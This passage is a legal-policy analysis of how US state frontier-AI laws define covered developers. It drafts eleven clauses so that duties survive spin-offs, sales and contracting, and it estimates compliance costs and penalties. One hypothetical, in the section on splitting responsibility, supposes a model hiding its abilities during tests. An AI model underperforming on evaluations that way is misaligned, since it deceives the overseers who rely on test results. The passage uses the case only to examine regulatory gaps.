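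L should not become responsible for T's model either, because it decides nothing about how T trains or releases it. A very capable student model could then have no covered developer. The EU can remedy this because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, even below the compute threshold. T, as the provider, would owe the heavier duties from the day the Commission informed it. The state acts include no such power.

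### One responsible party, joint responsibility or a split

When contractors, partners or cloud providers do some of the work, a statute can make one company responsible for every duty, make every company involved responsible for every duty, or give each company the duties it has the power to carry out.

| Allocation | Who owes duties in the example | Gap | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One responsible party | P | K and R owe nothing for dangers that only they can see or stop | None |
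| Joint responsibility | P, K and R, each for everything | A company may owe duties it has no power to perform | Three frameworks and three reports of each incident |
| Split by power | K for training, each holder of the weights for their security, P or R for release | Dangers that arise between stages, and decisions that no contract assigns | Overlapping security rules where several companies hold copies |

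Suppose K's engineers notice during training that the model is hiding its abilities in tests. If P alone is responsible, K need not tell anyone unless the contract requires it, and P may release the model without knowing. If all three are responsible, R must also publish a framework for a training run it never saw. If each owes duties according to what it controls, K must deal with the problem during training, but R could still release the model without knowing about it.

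The split seems best for most duties if the statute adds two rules. K should have to give P and R its test results and incident records along with the weights. P, which ordered the model, should owe any duty that nobody else clearly owes. P can then divide the work by contract, but omitting a duty from the contract will not leave it unassigned.

EU data protection law has split duties this way. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled on Fashion ID, a German clothing retailer whose website included Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, because installing the button made both possible. The retailer was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) similarly allocates duties among model providers, fine-tuners,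 integrators and deployers.

Joint responsibility suits incident reports better than frameworks. One report could satisfy the duty for all three companies, as long as it named them, and all three would be in breach if nobody filed. A duplicate report does little harm, and K may learn of an incident days before P.

The New York State Senate text of the amended New York act allows a large frontier developer to argue that another person or factor, including another company, was responsible for a harm. That argument is reasonable when a harm has several causes, but it should not excuse a missing report or framework. A court would probably not extend it to those omissions, because the clause refers only to harm, injury or damage.

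### Exempting ordinary suppliers and customers

Any rule broad enough to cover P and K could also cover companies that merely do business with them. The cloud provider's chips performed every operation in the run, and a data-labelling firm may have shaped the model's behaviour. Neither company decides how to test the model or when to release it. If these companies shared the developer's duties, the cloud provider would have to inspect its customers' confidential work, and the labelling firm would need a framework for a model it never sees.

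Customers also need an exemption. A hospital that fine-tunes P's model with 10^22 operations adds less than 0.01 percent to the computing power used to train it. In the scenarios in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a customer that integrates or lightly fine-tunes a model does not become its provider under the EU act. Without a similar rule, an American statute that covered everyone with some influence over a model could require thousands of such customers to file reports that repeat what P has already published.

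This exemption, like the one for passive investors, should depend on conduct. A cloud provider would lose it for a given model if it could choose the training data, veto a release or use the weights for its own products. Merely storing encrypted weights for P would not disqualify it. K could not claim the exemption by describing its work as "computing services", because it makes the training decisions.

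An exempt supplier can still owe a narrower duty. According to the California Legislature summary, SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to adopt written procedures for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The federal rule on remote access to chips likewise regulates data centres without treating them as developers. A cloud provider knows who is renting tens of thousands of chips, so it could report the rental to a regulator without reading the customer's code. The regulator could then ask P and K which of them is responsible for the run.

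## Writing the definition and running it on an example

The eleven short clauses below are one defensible way for a state legislature to define the covered developer so that duties survive restructuring. They leave the duties unchanged and keep the compute and revenue thresholds of the existing acts, because companies already know those thresholds, but change how the thresholds apply to corporate groups, buyers and contractors.

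### The group and its size

> 1. A "developer group" is a person and every other person that controls it, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or indirectly. "Person" includes an individual, a trust and any other nongovernmental body.

The definition treats the group as the unit because a parent can easily move chips, staff and weights between subsidiaries. The word "directly" avoids the apparent mistake in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The definition names individuals to cover founders who own several companies, and trusts to cover bodies like the one that elects most of Anthropic's board.

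> 2. A group is covered if its members together have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The count includes operations used on earlier versions of the model, and on any of the group's other models that generated a substantial part of the model's training data.

> 3. A covered group is large if its members together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, or spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the preceding 36 months.

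A developer that meets either test in clause 3 is large, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales still qualifies. At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a New York bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that also uses a spending test. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* that the bill covers companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, partly to include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. The bill would also let the state's AI office limit the computing power a developer uses, which would give a corporate group another reason to want its subsidiaries counted separately.

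Clause 3 needs a definition of research spending, and Ball's draft statute has a usable one. It leaves out general overhead but counts data, staff and contracted services, so a group cannot lower its total by hiring a contractor. His timing rule is less useful. It gives a developer 120 days to publish a framework after its audited accounts first show spending above the threshold, but a private laboratory's audited accounts may appear many months late or not at all.

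The spending test would not be enough to keep L in the upper tier after a spin-off. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, L's training run takes 50 million chip-hours, which would cost about $150 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Staff and experiments add to that, but a laboratory of L's size could easily spend less than $1 billion over three years.

### Control and the company that answers

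> 4. A person controls a company if it holds at least half of the votes, counting shares it has an option to acquire, or can appoint most of the board. The regulator may presume control if a person holds at least 10 percent of the votes or equity and meets at least one of these conditions: it names the chief executive or at least a quarter of the board, provides more than half of the company's revenue, has exclusive rights to a frontier model, or can veto a model's training or release. The person can rebut the presumption by showing that the company alone decides how to train, secure and release its models. Stakes held within one group, or by persons who have agreed to vote together, count as one stake.

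The first sentence covers most corporate groups, and a regulator can apply it from documents. The presumption is for companies in P's position after P cuts its stake to 49 percent. It resembles the Federal Reserve's schedule but is milder, because it starts at 10 percent of the votes instead of 5 and covers only the investor's purchases from the company, not its sales to the company. A cloud provider therefore does not become a laboratory's controller just by selling it computing power.

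> 5. The ultimate parent must name one company in the group that has the staff and authority to perform the duties. If it names none, it must perform them itself. The parent is liable for the named company's penalties if it holds half of that company's votes, can appoint most of its board or took part in the failure.

Naming one company to file the report prevents each subsidiary from assuming that another has filed it. The liability rule is narrower than the size rule. If the regulator only presumes that a company has control, that company's revenue counts toward the total, but it pays no fines unless it took part in the failure. If a founder personally owns several separate companies, no single company owns them all, so the highest company in the chain that owns the laboratory should have to name the one that files.

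### Buyers, spin-offs and contractors

> 6. Whoever can modify, release or resell a covered model with non-public weights owes the duties for that model. If the model belonged to a large group before a sale, spin-off or division, its later holders count as large for that model until they retire it or the regulator finds that it no longer poses a serious risk. A company also counts as large for any new frontier model it begins if, in the preceding 24 months, it belonged to a group that met the size test or took over such a group's model and a substantial part of its team.

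The first two sentences attach the duties to the existing model, and the third attaches them to the people likely to build the next one. The 24-month look-back copies the Federal Reserve's presumption that a company's control continues for two years after it reduces its stake. The duties in clause 6 depend on who can use the model, so they apply whether or not the seller keeps a licence. Keeping a licence was enough to defeat New York's original transfer clause. An unrelated buyer does not take on penalties for the seller's past violations unless it knew about the violations.

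> 7. A person trains a model if it performs the training, or if it decides what the model is for and engages someone else to train it. If parties agree to train a model together, or for one of them, the operations performed under that agreement count toward every party that trains the model. Each party owes the duties it has the power to perform, and the party that ordered the model owes the rest.

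Clause 7 again starts from Ball's draft, which defines a developer as someone who "determines training or fine-tuning objectives and performs or directs" the training or release. This covers P when P hires K, without any argument over the word "initiated". But the "and" may exclude K, which performs the training while P sets the objectives, so clause 7 separates the two roles. Clause 7 also leaves out Ball's rule that anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the new version. That rule would do more harm in a law that gives every developer some duties than it does in Ball's draft, where only developers that spend $1 billion must publish a safety framework.

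### Avoidance, exemptions and advance rulings

> 8. If a transaction leaves a covered model without a covered developer, or moves its developer into the lower tier, the regulator may, after notice and a hearing, order whoever holds the model, or whoever directs its development, to continue performing the duties. No penalty applies for the period before the order unless avoiding a duty was a principal purpose of the transaction. The other clauses do not limit this one.

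Clause 8 covers arrangements that nobody foresaw. It lets the regulator name a company as a covered developer instead of requiring the regulator to disregard the transaction, so it also works where there is no earlier arrangement to restore. The clause's final sentence counters the argument that succeeded in *Vogel Fertilizer*, that the legislature has already decided who is covered.

> 9. A person does not control a developer or train a model merely by investing passively, supplying computing power, data or other services, or using a model for the person's own operations when its developer hosts or licenses it. A person loses this exemption for a model if the person chooses its training data, can veto its training or release, or takes its weights for the person's own products.

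Without the words about licensing, clause 6 would cover customers that keep a copy of the weights on their own machines. A hospital with such a copy, for example, would become a covered developer because it could technically modify the weights.

> 10. A person may ask the regulator whether a planned arrangement would make it a covered developer or change its tier. The regulator must answer within 30 days, and the answer binds the regulator for as long as the facts match the request.

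The deadline may be too short. To rule quickly, a state has to pay for staff who can read a shareholder agreement, and Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's new AI office only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### Where a drafter could choose a lighter rule

Critics consider the existing acts too burdensome. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, includes New York's act among the examples in its "AI Terrible Ten" and complains of paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. The technology trade group CCIA objects that mandatory independent audits would add "inflexible compliance costs" without making anyone safer. A drafter who shares these concerns could keep the specimen's structure and change individual settings.

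| Subject | Specimen | Lighter choice | What the lighter choice would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Revenue or spending | Revenue and spending together | A rich laboratory with no sales |
| Training data from sister models | Counts toward the threshold | Does not count | Two models built in sequence to stay below it |
| Presumed control | From 10 percent | From 25 percent | P with 20 percent and the right to name the chief executive |
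| Parent's liability | Half of the votes is enough | Only a parent that took part | A laboratory left without money to pay |
| Duties after a spin-off | Until the model is retired | For 12 months | A model still in wide use in its second year |
| Avoidance orders | Based on effect | Based on purpose | Duties that lapse by accident |
| No answer from the regulator within 30 days | No ruling | The company is not covered | Requests that an understaffed office overlooks |

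The choice between effect and purpose probably matters most, because a clause limited to deliberate avoidance would rarely apply. The presumption of control is the easiest point to compromise on, because clause 6 keeps a separated laboratory in the upper tier for a time, regardless of how much of it the former parent still owns.

### The five changes under the specimen

Read literally, the state acts let some or all of the duties lapse under each of P's five possible changes. The specimen gives these results instead.

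| Change | Who owes the duties | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 each do half the training | The company P names, or P itself, in the upper tier | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| P spins L off on June 30, 2027 | L, in the upper tier for its existing model, and for any new frontier model it begins by June 30, 2029 | 6 |
| P cuts its stake to 49 percent but keeps the licence and names the chief executive | L, in the upper tier, with P presumed to control it | 4 and 6 |
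| K trains the model for P | P in the upper tier, and K in the lower tier for its part of the work | 3 and 7 |
| L sells the weights to N | N, in the upper tier for that model, and L for any copy it keeps | 6 |

In the split run, the group has used 1.8 × 10^26 operations and has $900 million in revenue. It therefore meets both tests however many subsidiaries share the work, and nobody would have to prove why P formed them.

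Clause 6 keeps L in the upper tier for two years after P cuts its stake to 49 percent, whether or not P still controls L. The presumption of control matters from the third year, when L begins a new model and L's tier depends on whether P's revenue still counts. P could then try to show that L decides for itself, but it would have to explain why it has no influence over L's releases when it names L's chief executive and buys everything L sells.

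K's revenue is $200 million, so it does not need a safety framework of its own, but P's framework has to cover K's work. P would therefore have to write security and testing requirements into the contract. Failing to do so would put P in breach, because clause 7 gives P every duty that K has no power to perform.

N takes on the upper-tier duties on the day it gets the weights, even if it has no revenue and no connection with P. This is the harshest result in the table. A start-up that buys a frontier model would have to publish a framework and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. N can offer L less to account for those costs, and it can ask the regulator to end the duties once the model is no longer dangerous. Some sales to small buyers would probably still fall through.

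The specimen also has gaps. P could avoid the presumption by holding only 9 percent of L while still naming its chief executive, although clause 7 would still cover P if P decided what L's models were for. An unrelated company could distil L's model into a smaller one below the compute threshold. Engineers who left with only their knowledge would carry no duties with them.

### A university spin-out and a passive fund

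Suppose a university has $3 billion in yearly revenue, mostly from its hospital. Some of its researchers start a company, S, and the university takes 20 percent of the shares and one of the five board seats. For years S trains small models, so the specimen does not apply to it. Then S raises money and trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $100 million at $3 per chip-hour.

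S is now a lower-tier covered developer, so it must publish the seven-item transparency report and report serious incidents. This is a light burden for a company that can afford such a run. The university's revenue does not count, because its one seat in five is less than a quarter of the board.

The result would change if one of the other directors resigned and S abolished the seat. The university would then have one seat in four, so the regulator could presume control, and the hospital's revenue would put S in the upper tier. The university could rebut the presumption, but it should not have to hire lawyers to do so because a director left. A sensible correction is to ignore the revenue of a university or charity that takes no part in training or release. New York's exemption for academic research would not help S, because it covers the university but not a company its researchers start.

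The second case is a fund, F, whose manager has $20 billion in yearly revenue. F owns 20 percent of a spun-off laboratory because it tracks the stock market, and it has no board seat, contract or veto. F's stake is above the 10 percent minimum, but none of the additional links in clause 4 applies, so F does not control the laboratory. If F also owned 20 percent of a competing laboratory, the two laboratories would not become affiliates and their computing power would not be combined.

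A plain ownership rule set at 20 percent would have failed this test because it would have added $20 billion to the revenue of every laboratory in which F held that much, and put competitors in the same group. Under the specimen, F can vote its shares and object to the chief executive's pay without consequences. If F negotiated a veto over releases, it would no longer be passive and would risk being presumed a controller.

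### How the regulator would learn of a restructuring

None of these clauses works if the regulator finds out about a sale two years later. New York already has the beginnings of a warning system in its disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate text, a large frontier developer must file a statement with:

- every name under which it does business, the address of its principal place of business and the address of each New York office;
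- everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it, if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held;
- in the same case, everyone who beneficially owned at least 5 percent at some point in the preceding five years;
- everyone who beneficially owns at least 50 percent of it, if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded;
- three contact people, the first of whom must answer the state's questions.

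The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. Illinois requires renewal every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California does not require such a statement.

The list of former owners is the most useful part for tracing a restructuring because it also covers the owners of the company's "predecessors". If a privately held P sold its entire stake in L, its name would stay on L's list for five years, provided L still had to file. However, the clause is carelessly drafted, since it refers to former owners of "such owner or its predecessors" when it apparently means the developer. Publicly traded companies do not have to list former owners.

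The statement also describes past events, and a developer that has dropped out of the upper tier no longer files one. The sample definition therefore needs a final clause.

> 11. A covered developer must notify the regulator at least 30 days before any transaction that would change who controls it, who can modify or release a covered model, or which company performs its duties.

Thirty days is also the usual waiting period for large mergers in the United States, so deal lawyers are used to it. The clause applies to both tiers and to transactions inside a group, which newspapers would not report. New York may not need a new statute to require this notice. Its act lets the office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, and advance notice of a model's sale seems to be such a requirement.

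The office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), does not appear to have proposed any rule on ownership or control as of early December 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, ahead of a January 1 deadline. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations. The unit was still hiring.

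DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department one of the country's most aggressive technology regulators. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn predicts vigorous enforcement, especially of the filing and fee rules, but is less sure about vaguer standards, such as which incidents developers must report. The test for whether P still controls L is similarly vague, at least until DIGIT defines control.

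DIGIT must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so competitors, journalists and former employees can see when a well-known laboratory disappears from it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states use an existing financial-regulatory platform to exchange confidential safety reports. States could share notices of restructuring the same way, which would help California most.

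### The federal retreat on beneficial ownership

State regulators will get little ownership information from the federal government. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least a quarter of them or had substantial control over them. Reporting began in January 2024, and a series of lawsuits challenged the requirement. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report.

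The original rule would have revealed little about P or L, because it exempted listed companies, most firms with more than 20 full-time employees and $5 million in sales, and their wholly owned subsidiaries. But if N was a new, independent company with few employees, it would have had to name its owners, and a state investigator could have obtained the names with a court's permission. Since March 2025, a Delaware company has been able to buy a frontier model without reporting its owners to any federal register.

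Other governments are going in the opposite direction. On November 30, 2026, Hong Kong's government proposed stronger ownership disclosure for companies and express trusts (trusts that people set up deliberately, usually in writing). The Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau's consultation paper, *Strengthening Hong Kong’s Status as an International Asset and Wealth Management Centre* (2026), aims to bring the territory into line with international standards against money laundering. Trusts deserve the attention because one concealed Suleiman Kerimov's American investments for a long time.

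Clause 11 should require L to name the buyer and the buyer's controllers, so that the statute does not depend on a general register for this information. New York's disclosure statement does not expressly require these names.

### What compliance costs

Whether a group would restructure to escape the upper tier depends partly on what the tier costs. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, Rinehart (2025) warns that such estimates for AI laws in general are "notoriously unreliable". The following figures for the example group are assumptions for 2028, when the upper-tier duties will apply in all three states.

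| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for the framework, assessments and filings (3 or 12 people at $400,000 each) | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Outside lawyers | $0.2 million | $1.0 million |
| Illinois audit | $0.4 million | $2.5 million |
| Share of the New York and Illinois regulators' costs | $0.2 million | $1.7 million |
| Total | $2.0 million | $10.0 million |

The last item covers what both states charge large developers for the cost of supervising them. The low figure assumes that each regulator spends $1 million a year, split among ten developers, and the high figure assumes $5 million split among six. Complying with three states' laws should cost much less than three times what it costs to comply with one. A lawyer at DLA Piper told the Cybersecurity Law Report that a developer following California's law is "most of the way there" in New York.

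A middle estimate of $5 million is about 0.6 percent of P's revenue. Much of that money would pay for testing and security work that a responsible laboratory would do anyway, so escaping the tier may save P less than $5 million.

A safety framework can cost far more than its paperwork if it delays a release. Suppose a new model would add $10 million a month to P's sales, and the framework requires three more months of testing. The delay would cost P $30 million in sales, six times the cost of the paperwork.

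### When evasion would pay

New York's fine for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. P takes in about $2.5 million a day, so it takes in the amount of the daily fine roughly every 35 seconds.

The larger penalties depend on how a court counts violations. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose the group releases one model in 2028 and ignores all its upper-tier duties that year. In each state, it fails to produce six documents: a framework, the risk summaries for the release, and four quarterly summaries on internal use. New York also requires a disclosure statement, and Illinois requires that statement and an audit report. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier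 AI Models*, reads the larger New York penalties as covering a missing disclosure statement, and the table assumes the same for Illinois.

| Maximum penalty for 2028 | All failures count as one violation | Each missing document counts |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $6 million |
| New York | $1 million | $19 million |
| Illinois | $1 million | $22 million |
| Daily fines in New York and Illinois | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
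| Total | $3.7 million | $47.7 million |

Evasion pays if the saving is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If all the failures count as one violation in each state, the group saves $5 million and risks at most $3.7 million, so it profits even if every state catches it. If each document counts as a violation, evasion pays only when the chance of paying the full penalty is below about 10 percent. Including the delayed release raises the saving to $35 million, and evasion then pays unless that chance is above 73 percent.

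These sums leave out damage to reputation, and a well-known laboratory might value its standing with customers and staff at far more than $5 million. They are also based on the maximum fine, which courts may not impose. The statute should at least specify that each missing document is a separate violation.

Restructuring changes the calculation because a company outside the upper tier commits none of these violations. Under a literal reading of the state acts, P could form N, move the weights there and save $5 million a year for perhaps $500,000 in legal and administrative costs. Its main risk would be New York's daily fine. P would be unlikely to carry out a spin-off just to save $5 million, because the bankers' and lawyers' fees are much higher. Under the specimen, moving the weights to N saves nothing, and N faces the full penalties if it then ignores the duties. The definition therefore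 matters more than the size of the fine for a cheap transfer inside a group.

### Fines based on group turnover and release bans

New York's original act allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which the 2026 amendment cut to $1 million and $3 million. Restoring the original amounts would deter a company of P's size but would do little to deter the largest groups, since a group with $400 billion in yearly revenue takes in $47.7 million in about an hour.

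A fine based on the whole group's turnover grows with the group. The EU's 3 percent limit for providers of general-purpose models would come to $27 million for P and $12 billion for the larger group. For P, evading the paperwork would be profitable only if the chance of paying the full fine was below 19 percent, but avoiding the three-month delay would be profitable even if the fine was certain. A 10 percent limit, as in the EU's Digital Markets Act, would raise P's maximum fine to $90 million and make evasion unprofitable if the chance of paying it exceeded 39 percent.

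Turnover fines make the definition of the group more important, because L has no revenue and a fine based on its turnover alone would be zero. They also make mistakes more expensive, so a drafter who adopts them should keep the narrow liability rule in clause 5. Without that rule, a company that the regulator only presumes to have control could be fined 3 percent of its sales over a report it had no power to write.

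A release ban works even against a company without revenue. Suppose $700 million of P's yearly sales depend on the model. Stopping those sales everywhere would cost P about $1.9 million a day. Fox-Sowell reports that RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York's attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state. If 7 percent of P's customers are in New York and spend as much as the others, such an order would cost P about $134,000 a day, 134 times the present fine for a missing statement. The state would not have to trace who owns N, because an order against N would stop N from offering the model.

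Requiring a company to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use is a disproportionate penalty for a late form, so the ban should apply only to the next release and end when the responsible company files what is missing. A cautious legislature would also require a judge to approve the ban. A ban on release puts no pressure on a group that keeps its best model for internal use, so in that case the state would have to rely on fines or an order limiting that use.
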